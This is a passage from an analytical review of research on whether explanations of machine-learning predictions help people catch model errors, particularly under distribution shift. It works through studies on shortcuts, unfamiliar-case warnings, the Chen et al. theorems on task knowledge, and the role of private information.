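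The message was also easy to use well, because it appeared only when the model was badly wrong and it prompted people to adjust. Someone who lowered the price whenever red text appeared would have looked just as perceptive as someone who had thought about bathrooms. The experiment had no unusual apartments that the model priced correctly, so it doesn't show how often such a message would lead people to abandon a good prediction.

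Even so, the result poses a problem for the argument from shift that distraction doesn't explain. Once the message had made people notice what was unusual, those who could see the $350,000 weight should have had an advantage, because only they knew exactly why the price was too high, but they had none. People could apparently tell from common sense about one-bedroom apartments that the price should come down, and knowing the weight didn't help them decide by how much.

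### Shortcuts, visible and hidden

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not once the model is in use. The supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* describes a model for diagnosing hip fractures that relied on which X-ray scanner and technician had produced the image. Such a model can do well as long as, say, one scanner handles most of a hospital's emergency patients. At a hospital that assigns its scanners differently, the same cue could be useless.

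An explanation that listed the scanner among the reasons for the diagnosis would expose this shortcut, since people know that scanners don't cause hip fractures. A heat map laid over the X-ray might not expose it, because the map shows only where in the image the model found its evidence, and a scanner may slightly change the contrast across the whole image. If the map highlighted the hip joint, a doctor could see nothing wrong with it.

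The number of bathrooms is a milder shortcut. In ordinary apartments it tends to rise with size and comfort, so a model can use it as a proxy for both. This fails for a small apartment with three bathrooms. The explanation displayed the weight for bathrooms, but paying more for an extra bathroom sounds reasonable, and the weight looks wrong only when considered alongside the apartment's single bedroom. To expose a shortcut, an explanation has to show it, and the person has to recognize that it doesn't fit the case.

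Seeing the model's workings did help the researchers find its fault. They could tell from the weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the odd apartments to exploit this, which they note would have been much harder with a black box. But they were looking for a weakness and could invent any apartment they liked, whereas the participants were trying to price the one in front of them. This suggests that explanations may be more useful for examining a model before anyone relies on it than for checking its answers one at a time.

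Even people who know that a dataset has changed find it difficult to work out how. In *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) asked 60 people, mostly young and recruited through university mailing lists, to identify how a new set of face photographs differed from an older one. The older set had 5,000 images and the new one had 10,000, of which 1,000 contained features that the researchers had chosen as the shift. Software ranked the images by how much they differed from the older set and showed similar images from both sets side by side. Participants had 10 to 20 minutes for each of two searches and could give up to five answers per search.

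Across all versions of the interface, 58 of the 60 participants noticed that people in the new set wore hats. Only 33 noticed more smiles, 26 noticed glasses, 15 noticed beards or moustaches, and nine noticed neckties. Participants also reported differences that did not exist, averaging from about half a difference to nearly two per search, depending on the interface and the set of changes. They were not judging a model's predictions or seeing explanations of them, so the study only tested whether people notice shifts. It suggests that people would miss a good many shifts in ordinary use, when they have no reason to look for one and no software to help. The supplement on clinicians recommends that hospitals give frontline staff a way to report suspected shifts. That seems sensible, but these results suggest that staff would miss the less conspicuous ones.

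The features the software used to judge similarity made a large difference, however. When participants started from one suspicious image, 13 of 15 noticed the smiles with features learned for detecting shift, but only 6 of 15 did with features from a general-purpose image model.

### Plain notices that a case is unfamiliar

The red message in the apartment experiment depended on the researchers' knowing which apartments were odd. In practice a program would have to work this out. One common method uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a new input *x* lies from the average training input *μ*, allowing for the way the features vary together:

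*D*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, which records how much each feature varies and how closely each pair of features is related. Suppose bedrooms and bathrooms have a correlation of 0.8. An apartment that is one standard deviation above average in both has a distance of about 1.1. An apartment that is one standard deviation below average in bedrooms and one above in bathrooms has a distance of about 3.2, even though neither number is unusual by itself. The method needs no information about the true price, and for that reason it cannot detect concept shift.

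In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) applied this method and a related one to existing health models, including models for skin cancer, lung sounds and Parkinson's disease. The models gave unreasonable predictions on data unlike their training data, and the detectors identified such data with high accuracy. The researchers then turned the detectors' output into a confidence score for users. In their user study, participants relied on high-scoring results when making a medical decision and disregarded low-scoring ones. Whether this improves their decisions depends on how often the low-scoring predictions are wrong.

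*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) studied people's reliance on models under covariate shift. In a later paper that cites it, *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues asked online participants to adjust an AI system's numerical predictions. The best adjustment was larger for unfamiliar cases than for familiar ones. People who saw both kinds of case made adjustments that were too similar across the two, and their final predictions were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of people who saw only one kind.

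People who saw only unfamiliar cases also did much better than people who saw a mixture, so they were apparently able and willing to correct the system on those cases. People who saw a mixture had trouble telling familiar cases from unfamiliar ones, or changing their behaviour from one case to the next. In a second experiment, a warning on unfamiliar cases reduced the distance from the best prediction by an average of 35%, an endorsement on familiar ones reduced it by 28%, and both together reduced it by 49%. If participants in that experiment started out as far off as those in the first, both labels together would still have left them 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind of case. A third experiment found that the labels also worked when some cases fell only slightly outside the range of the training data.

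The endorsement worked, which is a reason to label both kinds of case. A system that only issued warnings could make people more suspicious in every case, which would reduce accuracy if the model is usually right. Using both labels encourages people to trust the model in some cases and doubt it in others.

A notice compares the case with the training data, which people have not seen, and singles out particular cases for doubt. A feature-attribution explanation usually appears in the same format on every case, familiar or not, so people have to work out for themselves when it should worry them. But a bare notice doesn't show which way the model is likely to be wrong. The message about bedrooms and bathrooms also served partly as an explanation because it named the odd feature, which may be why people knew to lower the price. *Warnings and Endorsements* compares labels with no labels, not with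 explanations, but the fourth apartment experiment combined a notice with a view of the model's workings on the same cases. The notice helped whether or not people saw the workings. Showing the workings did harm when there was no notice and had no detectable benefit when there was one.

Another option is to tell people in advance where a model tends to fail. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people how an AI system performed on particular groups of cases. In a test with 225 participants and three tasks (spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds), this could raise the accuracy of people working with the system. For the bail model, the description might be that it is often wrong about defendants under 25. Somebody would first have to collect the true outcomes for enough young defendants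 to find this out. Descriptions therefore suit weaknesses that developers already know about, whereas a detector can flag a new kind of input the first time it appears.

### Plausible errors and irrelevant ones

Whether people notice an error also depends on what the wrong answer looks like. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) varied this in an experiment with assistants based on language models. European Union law requires online platforms to let users report illegal content and give their reasons. The experiment used an imitation social media site, where 450 participants in Germany were asked to look through 12 posts, two of them illegal, and choose the provision of German law that each illegal post broke.

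A third of the participants had no assistance. Another third saw one suggested provision with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. Each assisted participant got correct help on one illegal post and misleading help on the other. The researchers planted the errors rather than producing them through distribution shift, but a model under shift can make similar errors. Some planted suggestions were near misses, such as the law on incitement for a post that was hate speech. Some were related but too broad, and others were legally irrelevant.

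When the assistance was wrong, 46.0% of people who saw a single suggestion chose the right provision, against 74.0% of those who saw arguments on both sides. When the assistance was right, the figures were 86.7% and 82.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. If these rates are taken at face value, the single suggestion would lead to more correct choices overall only if the assistant were right more than about 86% of the time. People who saw the single suggestion were also faster when the assistance was right, taking a median of 204 seconds against 236.

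The balanced arguments helped mainly with near misses, suggestions that were wrong but plausible. Sekwenz and colleagues report that the arguments multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 11, but this must refer to near misses, because the overall percentages give a ratio of only about 3.3. They also describe an advantage for all three kinds of error, but their figures give a ratio of about 0.8 for irrelevant suggestions, which is no advantage. People who saw a single suggestion were already much better at rejecting an irrelevant one than a near miss. They could see both the post and the suggestion, so they seem to have failed on near misses because they didn't understand why one law fitted better than another. Arguments about the alternatives apparently supplied some of that knowledge.

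The study had no group that saw a suggestion without a rationale, so it compares two ways of explaining but doesn't measure the benefit of explaining. We also don't know which part of the balanced format helped. The format presented arguments for other provisions, but it also avoided highlighting an answer in advance, and that alone might have made people less likely to accept a wrong one.

The study's misrouting rates are easy to misread, because they don't measure whether people recognise cases outside a system's competence. When the assistance pointed to an irrelevant provision, 100% of people who saw balanced arguments and 95.5% of those who saw a single suggestion failed to choose an option marking the case as out of scope, which Sekwenz and colleagues count as misrouting. But the posts broke laws on the list and only the suggestion was out of scope, so a participant who ignored the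 bad advice and picked the right law would apparently count as having misrouted the report. The researchers attribute the result to a limitation of the measure or the interface.

Their enforcement results are more informative about the last step, acting on what one has understood. Participants also chose what the platform should do about each post. When the assistance suggested too broad a provision, 81.5% of people who saw a single suggestion and 91.7% of those who saw balanced arguments chose a severe measure such as removal (*p* = 0.149). The balanced arguments had helped people identify the right law, but they did not make their responses any more restrained.

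## Why explanations need human knowledge of the task

People who accepted a near miss in the experiment on illegal posts apparently did not know enough law to reject it. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue that every explanation depends on such knowledge. An explanation gives people information about the model, but they need to know something about the task to judge from it whether the model is right. The paper presents this argument as two theorems and adds an experiment on how people's beliefs affect their response to explanations.

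### What there is to understand

Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers that measured how well people understood a model when given explanations. Every measure concerned the right answer, the model's answer, or whether the two differ. The theory represents each of these as a function of an input *X*, such as a hotel review. The right answer is *f*(*X*), the model's prediction is *g*(*X*), and the error indicator *z*(*X*) is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match.

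People have their own approximations of these functions, which the theory marks with a superscript H.

| | Actual value | What the person believes |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | *Y* = *f*(*X*) | *Y*ᴴ = *f*ᴴ(*X*) |
| Model's answer | *Ŷ* = *g*(*X*) | *Ŷ*ᴴ = *g*ᴴ(*X*) |
| Whether the model is wrong | *Z* = *z*(*X*) | *Z*ᴴ = *z*ᴴ(*X*) |

*H* by itself stands for the person's task-specific intuitions, meaning their true or false beliefs about which facts matter to the task and how those facts relate to the answer. A doctor reading a scan might know where the prostate is and that dark areas suggest a tumour. Knowing that red highlights mean "deceptive" does not count as a task-specific intuition, because it is knowledge of the display. A function *e*(*g*) produces the explanation, *E*, from the input.

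Once people see the prediction, they know the model's answer, so *Ŷ*ᴴ = *Ŷ*. On a yes-or-no task, anyone who thinks the model is wrong must then think the other answer is right. This makes experiments hard to interpret. People who reject a wrong prediction may have spotted a flaw in the model, or they may have worked out the answer themselves and noticed that the model's was different. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers cannot tell which happened from data on decisions without further assumptions.

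### Emulation and discovery

In an emulation task, people already know the correct answers, so *Y*ᴴ = *Y*. Examples include sorting articles by topic and naming the objects in photographs, where researchers usually treat people's answers as the truth. In a discovery task, people only partly know the answers. The truth comes from events, such as whether a defendant reoffended or whether a reviewer stayed at the hotel. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) draw this distinction and describe emulation and discovery as two ends of a continuum. They also note that a task can be emulation for an expert and discovery for a novice.

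In a pure emulation task, where a person already knows the right answer, an explanation can't improve decisions about single cases because the person can compare the prediction with that answer. An explanation may still help a developer who wants to know why a model fails and how many other cases the fault affects. But real tasks are rarely so pure. Judging whether a beer review is positive takes only ordinary reading, yet unaided people in Bansal and colleagues' experiment scored 82%.

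### The two theorems

Theorem 1 is about people who cannot see the prediction. An explanation derived from *g* alone can improve their understanding of the model, measured as the correlation between *Ŷ*ᴴ and *Ŷ*.

When people can see the prediction, an explanation derived from *g* alone cannot raise the correlation between *Y*ᴴ and *Y*, or between *Z*ᴴ and *Z*, beyond what the prediction already makes possible (Theorem 2). Chen and colleagues conclude from this that complementary performance in discovery tasks is impossible "without extra assumptions about human intuitions".

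The paper gives the example of an alien who sorts articles by topic without understanding any human language. The model labels an article as sport and highlights "basketball". The alien learns that the model associates this word with sport and can better guess the model's label for the next article that contains it, as Theorem 1 allows. But "basketball" is only a string of bits to the alien. If the article were about a company's finances and mentioned a basketball sponsorship, the alien would miss a mistake that a human reader would see.

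The proof uses a causal diagram, in which arrows show what each quantity depends on. When the person sees neither an explanation nor the prediction, their guess about the model depends on the input and their intuitions, while the model's answer depends on the input and *g*. Nothing connects the person to *g*, so for a given input the guess and the model's answer are independent. An explanation depends on *g* and so connects the person to it, which gives Theorem 1.

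Theorem 2 is straightforward for emulation tasks, because people who know *Y* and see *Ŷ* also know *Z*. For discovery tasks, the diagram implies that *E* is independent of *Y* and *Z* given *X* and *g*. Chen and colleagues also assume that *Ŷ* is the best prediction *g* can provide. A person with no intuitions has no other information about the answer, so their best policy is to copy *Ŷ*, with or without an explanation.

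The independence is easy to establish because the input and the model together determine the explanation, so once both are fixed, the explanation adds no information. But people do not know *g*. They have seen one label, and they might learn more about the model from an explanation. Since the model was trained on real outcomes, it contains some information about *f*. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that *Ŷ* is the best *g* can provide, because that assumption has to rule out this possibility.

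Theorem 2 also describes the most a rational person could achieve, and real people often achieve less. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, a task on which unaided people barely beat chance. Compared with showing only the model's prediction, highlighting the words the model relied on raised accuracy by ten percentage points, showing similar reviews raised it by eight, and highlighting random words raised it by seven (95% interval 3 to 10).

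Random highlights contain no information about the review or the model. They presumably helped by making people follow a good model more often. So people who know nothing about a task can have a positive explanation benefit, but by Theorem 2 they can't do better than they would by always following the model.

### Relevance and mechanism

Chen and colleagues describe two ways existing knowledge can help people find a model's errors. People can judge relevance, which is whether the model used information that ought to matter. For example, someone might distrust a prediction of reoffending because it relied on race. People can also judge mechanism, which is whether the model connected the information to the answer in the right way. Someone who believed that education reduces reoffending would object if a model predicted that a defendant would reoffend because he was well educated. The participant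 in Liu and colleagues' pilot study who couldn't see why violent offences counted towards good behaviour was judging mechanism.

People may be unable to use such beliefs to question the model until they see an explanation. A person who believes that education reduces reoffending can object to the model's use of education only after learning that the model used it. An explanation could therefore improve decisions even if it adds no information about the answer.

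It works only if explanations clash with people's beliefs more often when the model is wrong. Suppose that on a yes-or-no task a person rejects every prediction whose explanation clashes with their beliefs and accepts the rest. Let *m* be the model's accuracy, *c*₁ the share of wrong predictions that produce a clash, and *c*₀ the share of right ones that do. The person gains a case for each wrong prediction rejected and loses one for each right prediction rejected, so

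accuracy gain = (1 − *m*)*c*₁ − *m* *c*₀.

This is positive only if *c*₁/*c*₀ is greater than *m*/(1 − *m*). For a model that is right 80% of the time, clashes must be more than four times as common on wrong predictions as on right ones. At 60% accuracy, they need only be more than one and a half times as common. When distribution shift lowers the model's accuracy, people's beliefs therefore don't have to separate wrong predictions from right ones as well, provided the shift does not also make those beliefs less reliable.

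### What "Chicago" can teach

Explanations can also teach people something new. The standard example comes from a dataset of 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, half taken from a travel site and half invented by paid workers asked to imagine a stay. A model trained on these reviews treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of deception. Lai, Liu and Tan suggest that people imagining a visit tend to name the city, whereas real guests mention specific places. A reader who worked this out from the highlights would have learned something about deception, and in the theory's terms, *E* would have changed *H* for later cases.

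Chen and colleagues use "Chicago" to illustrate both routes. In their discussion of relevance, people recognise that the word should not count and treat the prediction as more likely to be wrong, while in their discussion of new knowledge, people learn that it should count. The model was 86% accurate on new reviews of the same hotels, so rejecting predictions because of clashes would help only if clashes were at least about six times as common on wrong predictions as on right ones. Objections to "Chicago" based only on the reader's surprise would probably not meet that threshold.

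Lai, Liu and Tan tested whether people could learn such patterns from a tutorial. Some of the 480 online participants studied ten reviews with highlights, some read guidelines drawn from research on deception, some did both, and a control group had no tutorial. They then judged 20 reviews without help. People who had a tutorial scored about 60%, and only two of the five tutorials produced significantly better results than no tutorial. According to the guidelines, genuine reviews use more concrete language and more detail about space and location, which is close to the reason behind "Chicago". But people who read the guidelines did not do detectably better than people who saw only examples.

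In a smaller think-aloud study of 16 graduate students, all 12 who saw example reviews were confused about why particular words were highlighted. Seven relied on memorising words or matching patterns, and one recited that "Chicago is deceptive". These students had learned something about *g* but not why it might be true of *f*.

In a second experiment, participants who saw coloured highlights while judging each review scored above 70%. Red words counted towards "deceptive" and green words towards "genuine", so the colours largely revealed the model's prediction. Adding the predicted label made no significant difference, and single-colour highlights, which did not show which label a word supported, were not significantly better than no help. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from following the model.

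An explanation that teaches a general reason could help more under distribution shift than on familiar cases. Lai, Liu and Tan note that in a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" might be part of a specific comparison, which would make the review more believable. Someone who had only memorised the word as a warning sign would misread it, while someone who understood the pattern might instead be wary of a review that kept saying "New York". This experiment did not test such a shift, because it covered only Chicago hotels.

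*Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) uses a language model to supply the missing reasons by generating conjectures about what predictive words have in common. For "hotel", "Chicago" and "millennium", the conjecture was that deceptive reviews favour generic terms and prominent place or brand names. The paper tests whether such conjectures improve the language model's own classifications, including those of reviews of hotels in other cities. These tests don't show whether the conjectures would help people, but a person could at least apply one like this to reviews of New York hotels.

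### Explanations that draw on more than the model

Theorem 2 applies only to explanations derived from *g* alone, as many are. LIME and SHAP, two common methods for calculating how much each feature contributed to a prediction, fit a simpler model to the original model's predictions. Counterfactual explanations also use only the model's predictions.

Other explanations include information from outside the model. If a loan officer sees a similar past application and learns whether that borrower repaid, the repayment is a fact about *f*. In Bansal and colleagues' logic task, a person wrote the arguments, so the theorem does not rule out a benefit. No benefit appeared, so outside information doesn't guarantee one.

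Chen and colleagues recommend deliberately building *f* and *z* into explanations. For example, one could tell people that the model is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important word, which even the alien could use. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) take the idea further in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. Using past cases with known outcomes and recorded human decisions, they estimate how much a prediction could improve on the information already in people's decisions, then calculate how much each feature contributes to that improvement.

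They call the resulting explanation ILIV-SHAP. In their online experiment, people who saw it with an ordinary SHAP explanation improved more over working alone than people who saw only SHAP or no explanation. This fits the theory, since ILIV-SHAP contains information about outcomes that ordinary SHAP lacks. However, ILIV-SHAP requires data that many organisations do not have.

### When the label is not the best the model can offer

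The assumption that *Ŷ* is the best prediction *g* can provide is doubtful in two common situations.

When people see only a model's label, an explanation can tell them much more about where its errors are, even if they know as little about the task as an alien would. A model may classify two reviews as deceptive, one by a wide margin and the other by a narrow one. Suppose it is right on 95% of wide-margin cases and 55% of narrow-margin cases, and that half the cases are of each kind. An explanation that reveals the margin shows the alien which labels are more likely to be wrong. It can't improve the alien's accuracy on a yes-or-no task, because even the narrow-margin labels are more likely right than wrong. Accepting every label gives 75% accuracy with or without the explanation.

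This is a problem for the half of Theorem 2 that concerns *Z*ᴴ, and it matters in practice. If the alien could send half the cases to a specialist who is right 90% of the time, choosing the narrow ones would raise overall accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 82.5% for choosing at random. The theorem is more likely to hold if people already see the model's confidence as well as its label, as Bansal and colleagues' comparison group did.

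The other situation is distribution shift. Suppose a fraud model learned from data in which 10% of transactions were fraudulent. It gives one transaction a 30% chance of fraud and so labels it "legitimate". If fraud has since risen to 30% of transactions and nothing else has changed, Bayes' rule puts the chance for this transaction at about 62%, so the better label is "fraud". A person who knew about the rise could make this correction from the model's score, even without knowing anything about what fraud looks like, but could not make it from the label alone. Chen and colleagues could reply that knowing the new fraud rate is itself task knowledge. That would preserve the theorem, but "intuition" would then cover almost any helpful fact.

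The assumption is also questionable for language models that write out their reasoning. If a model did a calculation correctly but then stated the wrong total, a reader who knew nothing about the subject could copy the right number from the working. This may be partly why reasoning traces in the study of false trust helped people who could not solve the problems themselves, although those people may have known enough to follow steps they couldn't have produced.

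### Learning over many cases

The theorems concern one case at a time and hold the person's beliefs fixed, but people who work with a model for months can learn from it. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues extend the theory to beliefs that change over time. They conclude that seeing more predictions improves people's understanding of *g*, but cannot improve their understanding of *f* or *z* beyond what *g* contains unless they also have intuitions.

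That conclusion depends on people not finding out the true answers. Suppose the alien does find them out while sorting articles into sport and everything else. Of 40 articles the model labelled as sport, the alien sees that the model was right on 19 of the 20 that highlighted "basketball" but only 8 of the 20 that highlighted "court", because many of the "court" articles were about lawsuits. If the pattern continues and the alien reverses the label whenever it sees "court", it will get about 31 of the next 40 right, compared with the model's 27, without understanding either word. A well-trained model should seldom be wrong on most of a recognisable group of familiar cases, but it could be after a distribution shift.

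In the theory's terms, the alien has acquired an intuition from the outcomes. The explanation helped by sorting the cases into groups whose error rates the alien could learn. This may be one reason experiments that combined explanations with feedback had better results in Berger and colleagues' analysis, although that comparison was only correlational.

### How much the corollary proves

The corollary is true almost by definition. A person with no intuitions has nothing to contribute about the right answer. The model is already giving its best prediction, and the explanation comes from the model, so the team has no information that could make it more accurate than the model.

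The wording also blurs the difference between a person having no task knowledge and a researcher making no assumption about that knowledge. The proof concerns the first case. In the second, participants may still know a great deal, and their teams with the model can outperform the model alone, as they did on beer reviews. Complementary performance requires people to have task knowledge, whether or not anyone has assumed it.

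The theorems are still useful because they show what researchers need to specify when they make a claim about explanations. If a study reports that highlights improved bail decisions, we should ask what participants believed about age and criminal records, and how often the highlights led them to apply those beliefs to a mistake. Chen and colleagues recommend that researchers measure or control such beliefs.

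The theory is less successful at explaining why explanations so often fail, because task knowledge seems to be necessary but not enough. Chen and colleagues plausibly suggest that results on fake hotel reviews were poor because people lacked useful intuitions. But people understand beer reviews well, and highlights didn't help there either. Fok and Weld agree that people need task knowledge to check an answer, since nobody can check a route through a maze without knowing what counts as a valid path. They add that explanations meant to engage people's intuitions have not produced complementary performance on most tasks.

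### Between full knowledge and none

An explanation drawn only from the model can raise accuracy above what either the person or the model achieves alone, but only for people with partial knowledge of the task. People who know all the answers have no room to improve, and people who know nothing about the task can at best match the model.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It describes two kinds of imperfect decision-maker whom explanations could help. The first gets only an imprecise version of the information in a case, as when a reader skims a long review, and an explanation can make the useful parts easier to extract. The second has sound beliefs but applies them inconsistently, perhaps for lack of time, and can check how well what the explanation highlights matches those beliefs to estimate whether the prediction is right. The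 paper also considers a person who knows nothing about how the facts or the predictions relate to the truth. That person cannot judge the prediction or the explanation, and could benefit only if the explanation directly stated something like the probability that the model is right.

The paper's reanalysis shows how hard it is to find people in the middle. For beer and book reviews, explanations could add little to what people's own decisions already reflected, which puts those tasks near the emulation end. People had far more to gain on fake hotel reviews, but random highlights produced a gain of seven points, compared with ten for real highlights. At most about three points seem to have come from the content of the real highlights, and the intervals for the two kinds of highlight overlap.

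When a person has partial knowledge of the task, an explanation helps only if it connects that knowledge to a case they would otherwise get wrong. Someone who can already tell which predictions are wrong gains nothing from an explanation, and someone who knows only about the easy cases may know nothing relevant to the model's mistakes.

### The income experiment

Chen and colleagues studied how people respond when an explanation fits or contradicts their beliefs, though they note that their experiment does not directly test the theorems. On the crowdsourcing site Prolific, 242 US adults each judged whether eight people earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw a prediction and an explanation that named the one feature behind it. The researchers wrote the predictions and explanations themselves instead of using a real model, so that they could control how well these matched common beliefs.

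136 participants saw profiles that gave a person's age and education. The other 106 saw only "feature A" and "feature B" with values between 0 and 1, which was meant to remove their intuitions. People agreed with 70.64% of predictions when the features were anonymised, compared with 54.32% when they were named (*p* < 0.001). Chen and colleagues conclude that people rely on the model when they have no strong intuitions about the task.

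Every profile set education against age, describing either someone aged 23 to 26 with a master's degree or someone aged 46 to 49 who had left education after middle school. The researchers expected people to believe that income rises with both age and education and that education matters more. Only 70 of the 136 participants who saw named features held all of these beliefs, and the following results cover only those 70.

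| Prediction | Feature named in the explanation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate earns more than $50,000, or older person earns less | Education | 90.71% |
| Graduate earns more than $50,000, or older person earns less | Age | 83.57% |
| Graduate earns less than $50,000, or older person earns more | Age | 25.00% |
| Graduate earns less than $50,000, or older person earns more | Education | 22.14% |

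Half the predictions contradicted the belief that education matters more, and that proportion largely determines how named features compare with anonymised ones. The 70 participants who saw named features agreed with about 87% of the predictions that matched their beliefs and 24% of those that didn't. At those rates, they would have agreed with the model more often than the anonymised group did if fewer than about a quarter of the predictions had contradicted their beliefs. The result could therefore reverse with a model that usually makes sensible predictions.

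The groups also differed in other ways. Participants with anonymised features read that a neural network had combined age, education and many other factors into the two features, which may have made the model seem more sophisticated. Participants with named features first answered questions about income, age and education, which may have made them more likely to use their own beliefs.

The reported figures are also inconsistent. An appendix gives the anonymised group's agreement rate for each type of profile, and these rates average about 45%, which would reverse the finding. The mistake is probably in the appendix, because none of the rates is a possible percentage of 106 people, but the paper does not resolve the discrepancy.

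The comparison between 90.71% and 83.57% is cleaner because the predictions were identical and only the explanation changed (*p* = 0.017). It shows that people respond to what an explanation contains. The difference is ten decisions out of 140, eight of them about the young graduates. It is odd to read that someone earns a high income because she is 24, but less odd to read that a 46-year-old with little schooling earns a low one because of his age.

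Changing the prediction had a much larger effect, about 60 points. When the prediction contradicted people's beliefs, the feature named in the explanation made little difference. Participants seem to have compared the prediction with their own answer and given the explanation little weight. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with the contradictory predictions would have fallen even if people had ignored the explanations.

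The experiment measured agreement, and the paper doesn't report accuracy, so we can't tell whether participants who rejected a prediction were right to do so. It also had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so we can't estimate the benefit of explanations. People's intuitions can improve their decisions only if explanations clash with those intuitions more often when the model is wrong than when it is right. The researchers decided in advance which explanations would clash, so the experiment could not measure how often this happens when a real model is wrong.

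## Facts the person has and the model lacks

Participants in the income experiment saw the same facts that the model had supposedly used, so they could add only their beliefs about income. In many jobs, people also have facts about the case that the model lacks. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of hotlines for reporting child abuse, where a risk model has a family's administrative records but only the call worker hears the caller. Similarly, teachers can see a pupil's body language, which classroom software usually cannot.

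Facts that the person has and the model lacks are private information, which differs from the task knowledge in Chen and colleagues' theory. A model can learn from past loans that people who lose their jobs are more likely to default, which is task knowledge. It cannot learn from those loans that a particular borrower lost her job yesterday, which is private information, although it could use that fact if someone entered it. Private information also has little to do with expertise, since a patient's sister may know about a symptom that no one has mentioned to the specialist. But people need some task knowledge to use a private fact, because they have to know whether it makes the outcome more or less likely.

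### Using a private fact without an explanation

People can use a private fact without knowing how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model puts the borrower's chance of default at 20%, and the loan officer knows about the lost job. If such news is three times as common among borrowers who default as among otherwise similar borrowers who repay, Bayes' rule gives

new odds of default = (odds from the model) × p(news | default, input) / p(news | repayment, input).

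The odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, and the probability from 20% to about 43%. The officer can refuse or reduce the loan without seeing an explanation.

This calculation assumes that the model had no data on the lost job. If the model's inputs included bank payroll data that showed the loss, the 20% would already reflect it, and the officer would be counting it twice. A list of the model's inputs would prevent this mistake, and the bank would have to write it only once.

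An explanation of the individual prediction matters more when the officer knows that one of the model's inputs is wrong. For example, she may know that the income on the application is out of date but not know the current figure. (If she did, she could correct the application and rerun the model, which would be better than any explanation.) How much she should trust the prediction depends on how much income affected it. A feature-attribution explanation can show her this, but a list of inputs can't, because income is on the list for every application.

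An explanation can also help when the model lacks a fact that would change the meaning of information it has. If the explanation shows that the model recommends refusing a loan mainly because of a gap in employment, and the loan officer knows that the borrower was on parental leave, she has good reason to doubt the recommendation. If the gap barely affected the recommendation, knowing about the leave gives her no reason to overrule the model.

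### The corrupt field

A simple calculation shows how much this knowledge could help. Suppose that in a yes-or-no task, a model relies on field A in half of cases and field B in the other half. The model is right 90% of the time when the field it relies on is sound and 50% when that field is corrupt. A person working alone is right 70% of the time, with errors independent of the model's. Field B is always sound, but in 20% of cases field A is corrupt and the person knows it.

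When A is sound, the person should follow the model and will be right 90% of the time. When A is corrupt, the model might have relied on either field, so its accuracy averages 70%, the same as the person's own. Knowing about the corruption therefore doesn't help. Whether the person follows the model in these cases or decides alone, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%, the same as the model's.

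An explanation that names the field breaks this tie. If A is corrupt and the explanation names B, the person can follow the model and be right 90% of the time. If it names A, the person can ignore the model and be right 70% of the time instead of 50%. Accuracy on cases with a corrupt A rises to 80%, and overall accuracy rises to 88%.

| | A corrupt in 20% of cases | A corrupt in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
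| Model alone | 86% | 78% |
| Person shown the prediction | 86% | 78% |
| Person shown the prediction and explanation | 88% | 84% |
| Explanation benefit | 2 points | 6 points |

The right-hand column represents a distribution shift, in which the recorded value of A becomes an unreliable guide to the outcome in many more cases. The shift triples the benefit of explanations for a person who knows which entries are corrupt. Someone unaware of the corruption gains nothing from explanations in either column, because they will follow the model whichever field the explanation names.

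More generally, the benefit is *q* × *r* × (*h* − *w*), where *q* is the share of cases in which the person knows that a field is corrupt, *r* is the share of those cases in which the model relied on that field, and *h* and *w* are the person's and the model's accuracy when it did. In the first column this is 0.2 × 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.02. If the person also needs field A to judge the case, *h* may fall towards 0.5, and the benefit of ignoring the model towards zero.

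False suspicions also do harm. When the person wrongly thinks A is corrupt, an explanation that names A leads them to replace a prediction that is right 90% of the time with a judgment that is right 70% of the time. This 20-point loss equals the gain from a justified suspicion. If false suspicions arise in a share *f* of all cases, the benefit falls to 0.1 × (*q* − *f*), which is zero when false suspicions are as common as justified ones.

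That result assumes that people shown only the prediction would follow it despite their suspicions. If they instead decided alone whenever they were suspicious, and had true suspicions in 20% of cases and false ones in 20%, they would score 82%. The explanation would bring them back to 86%, because it would show that the model hadn't used A in half of the cases where they were suspicious. So an explanation can help even unreasonably suspicious people by limiting how often they act on their suspicions, although they would do just as well by always following the model.

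The explanation also has to be accurate. If it named the wrong field 20% of the time, the person would sometimes reject good predictions and accept bad ones, and the two-point benefit would shrink to 1.2 points.

### What an ideal reasoner would gain

Private information may seem to guarantee that an explanation has some value, but it doesn't for a perfect reasoner. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues measure the worth of any set of signals *V* by the score of someone who knows exactly how those signals relate to the truth and always takes the best action:

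*R*(*V*) = E*ᵥ*[max*ₐ* E(*u*(*a*, *s*) | *v*)],

where *u*(*a*, *s*) is the value of taking action *a* when the truth is *s*. Let *X* be everything the person can see about the case, including any private facts, *Ŷ* the prediction and *Z* the explanation. In these terms, their result about the perfect statistician is that

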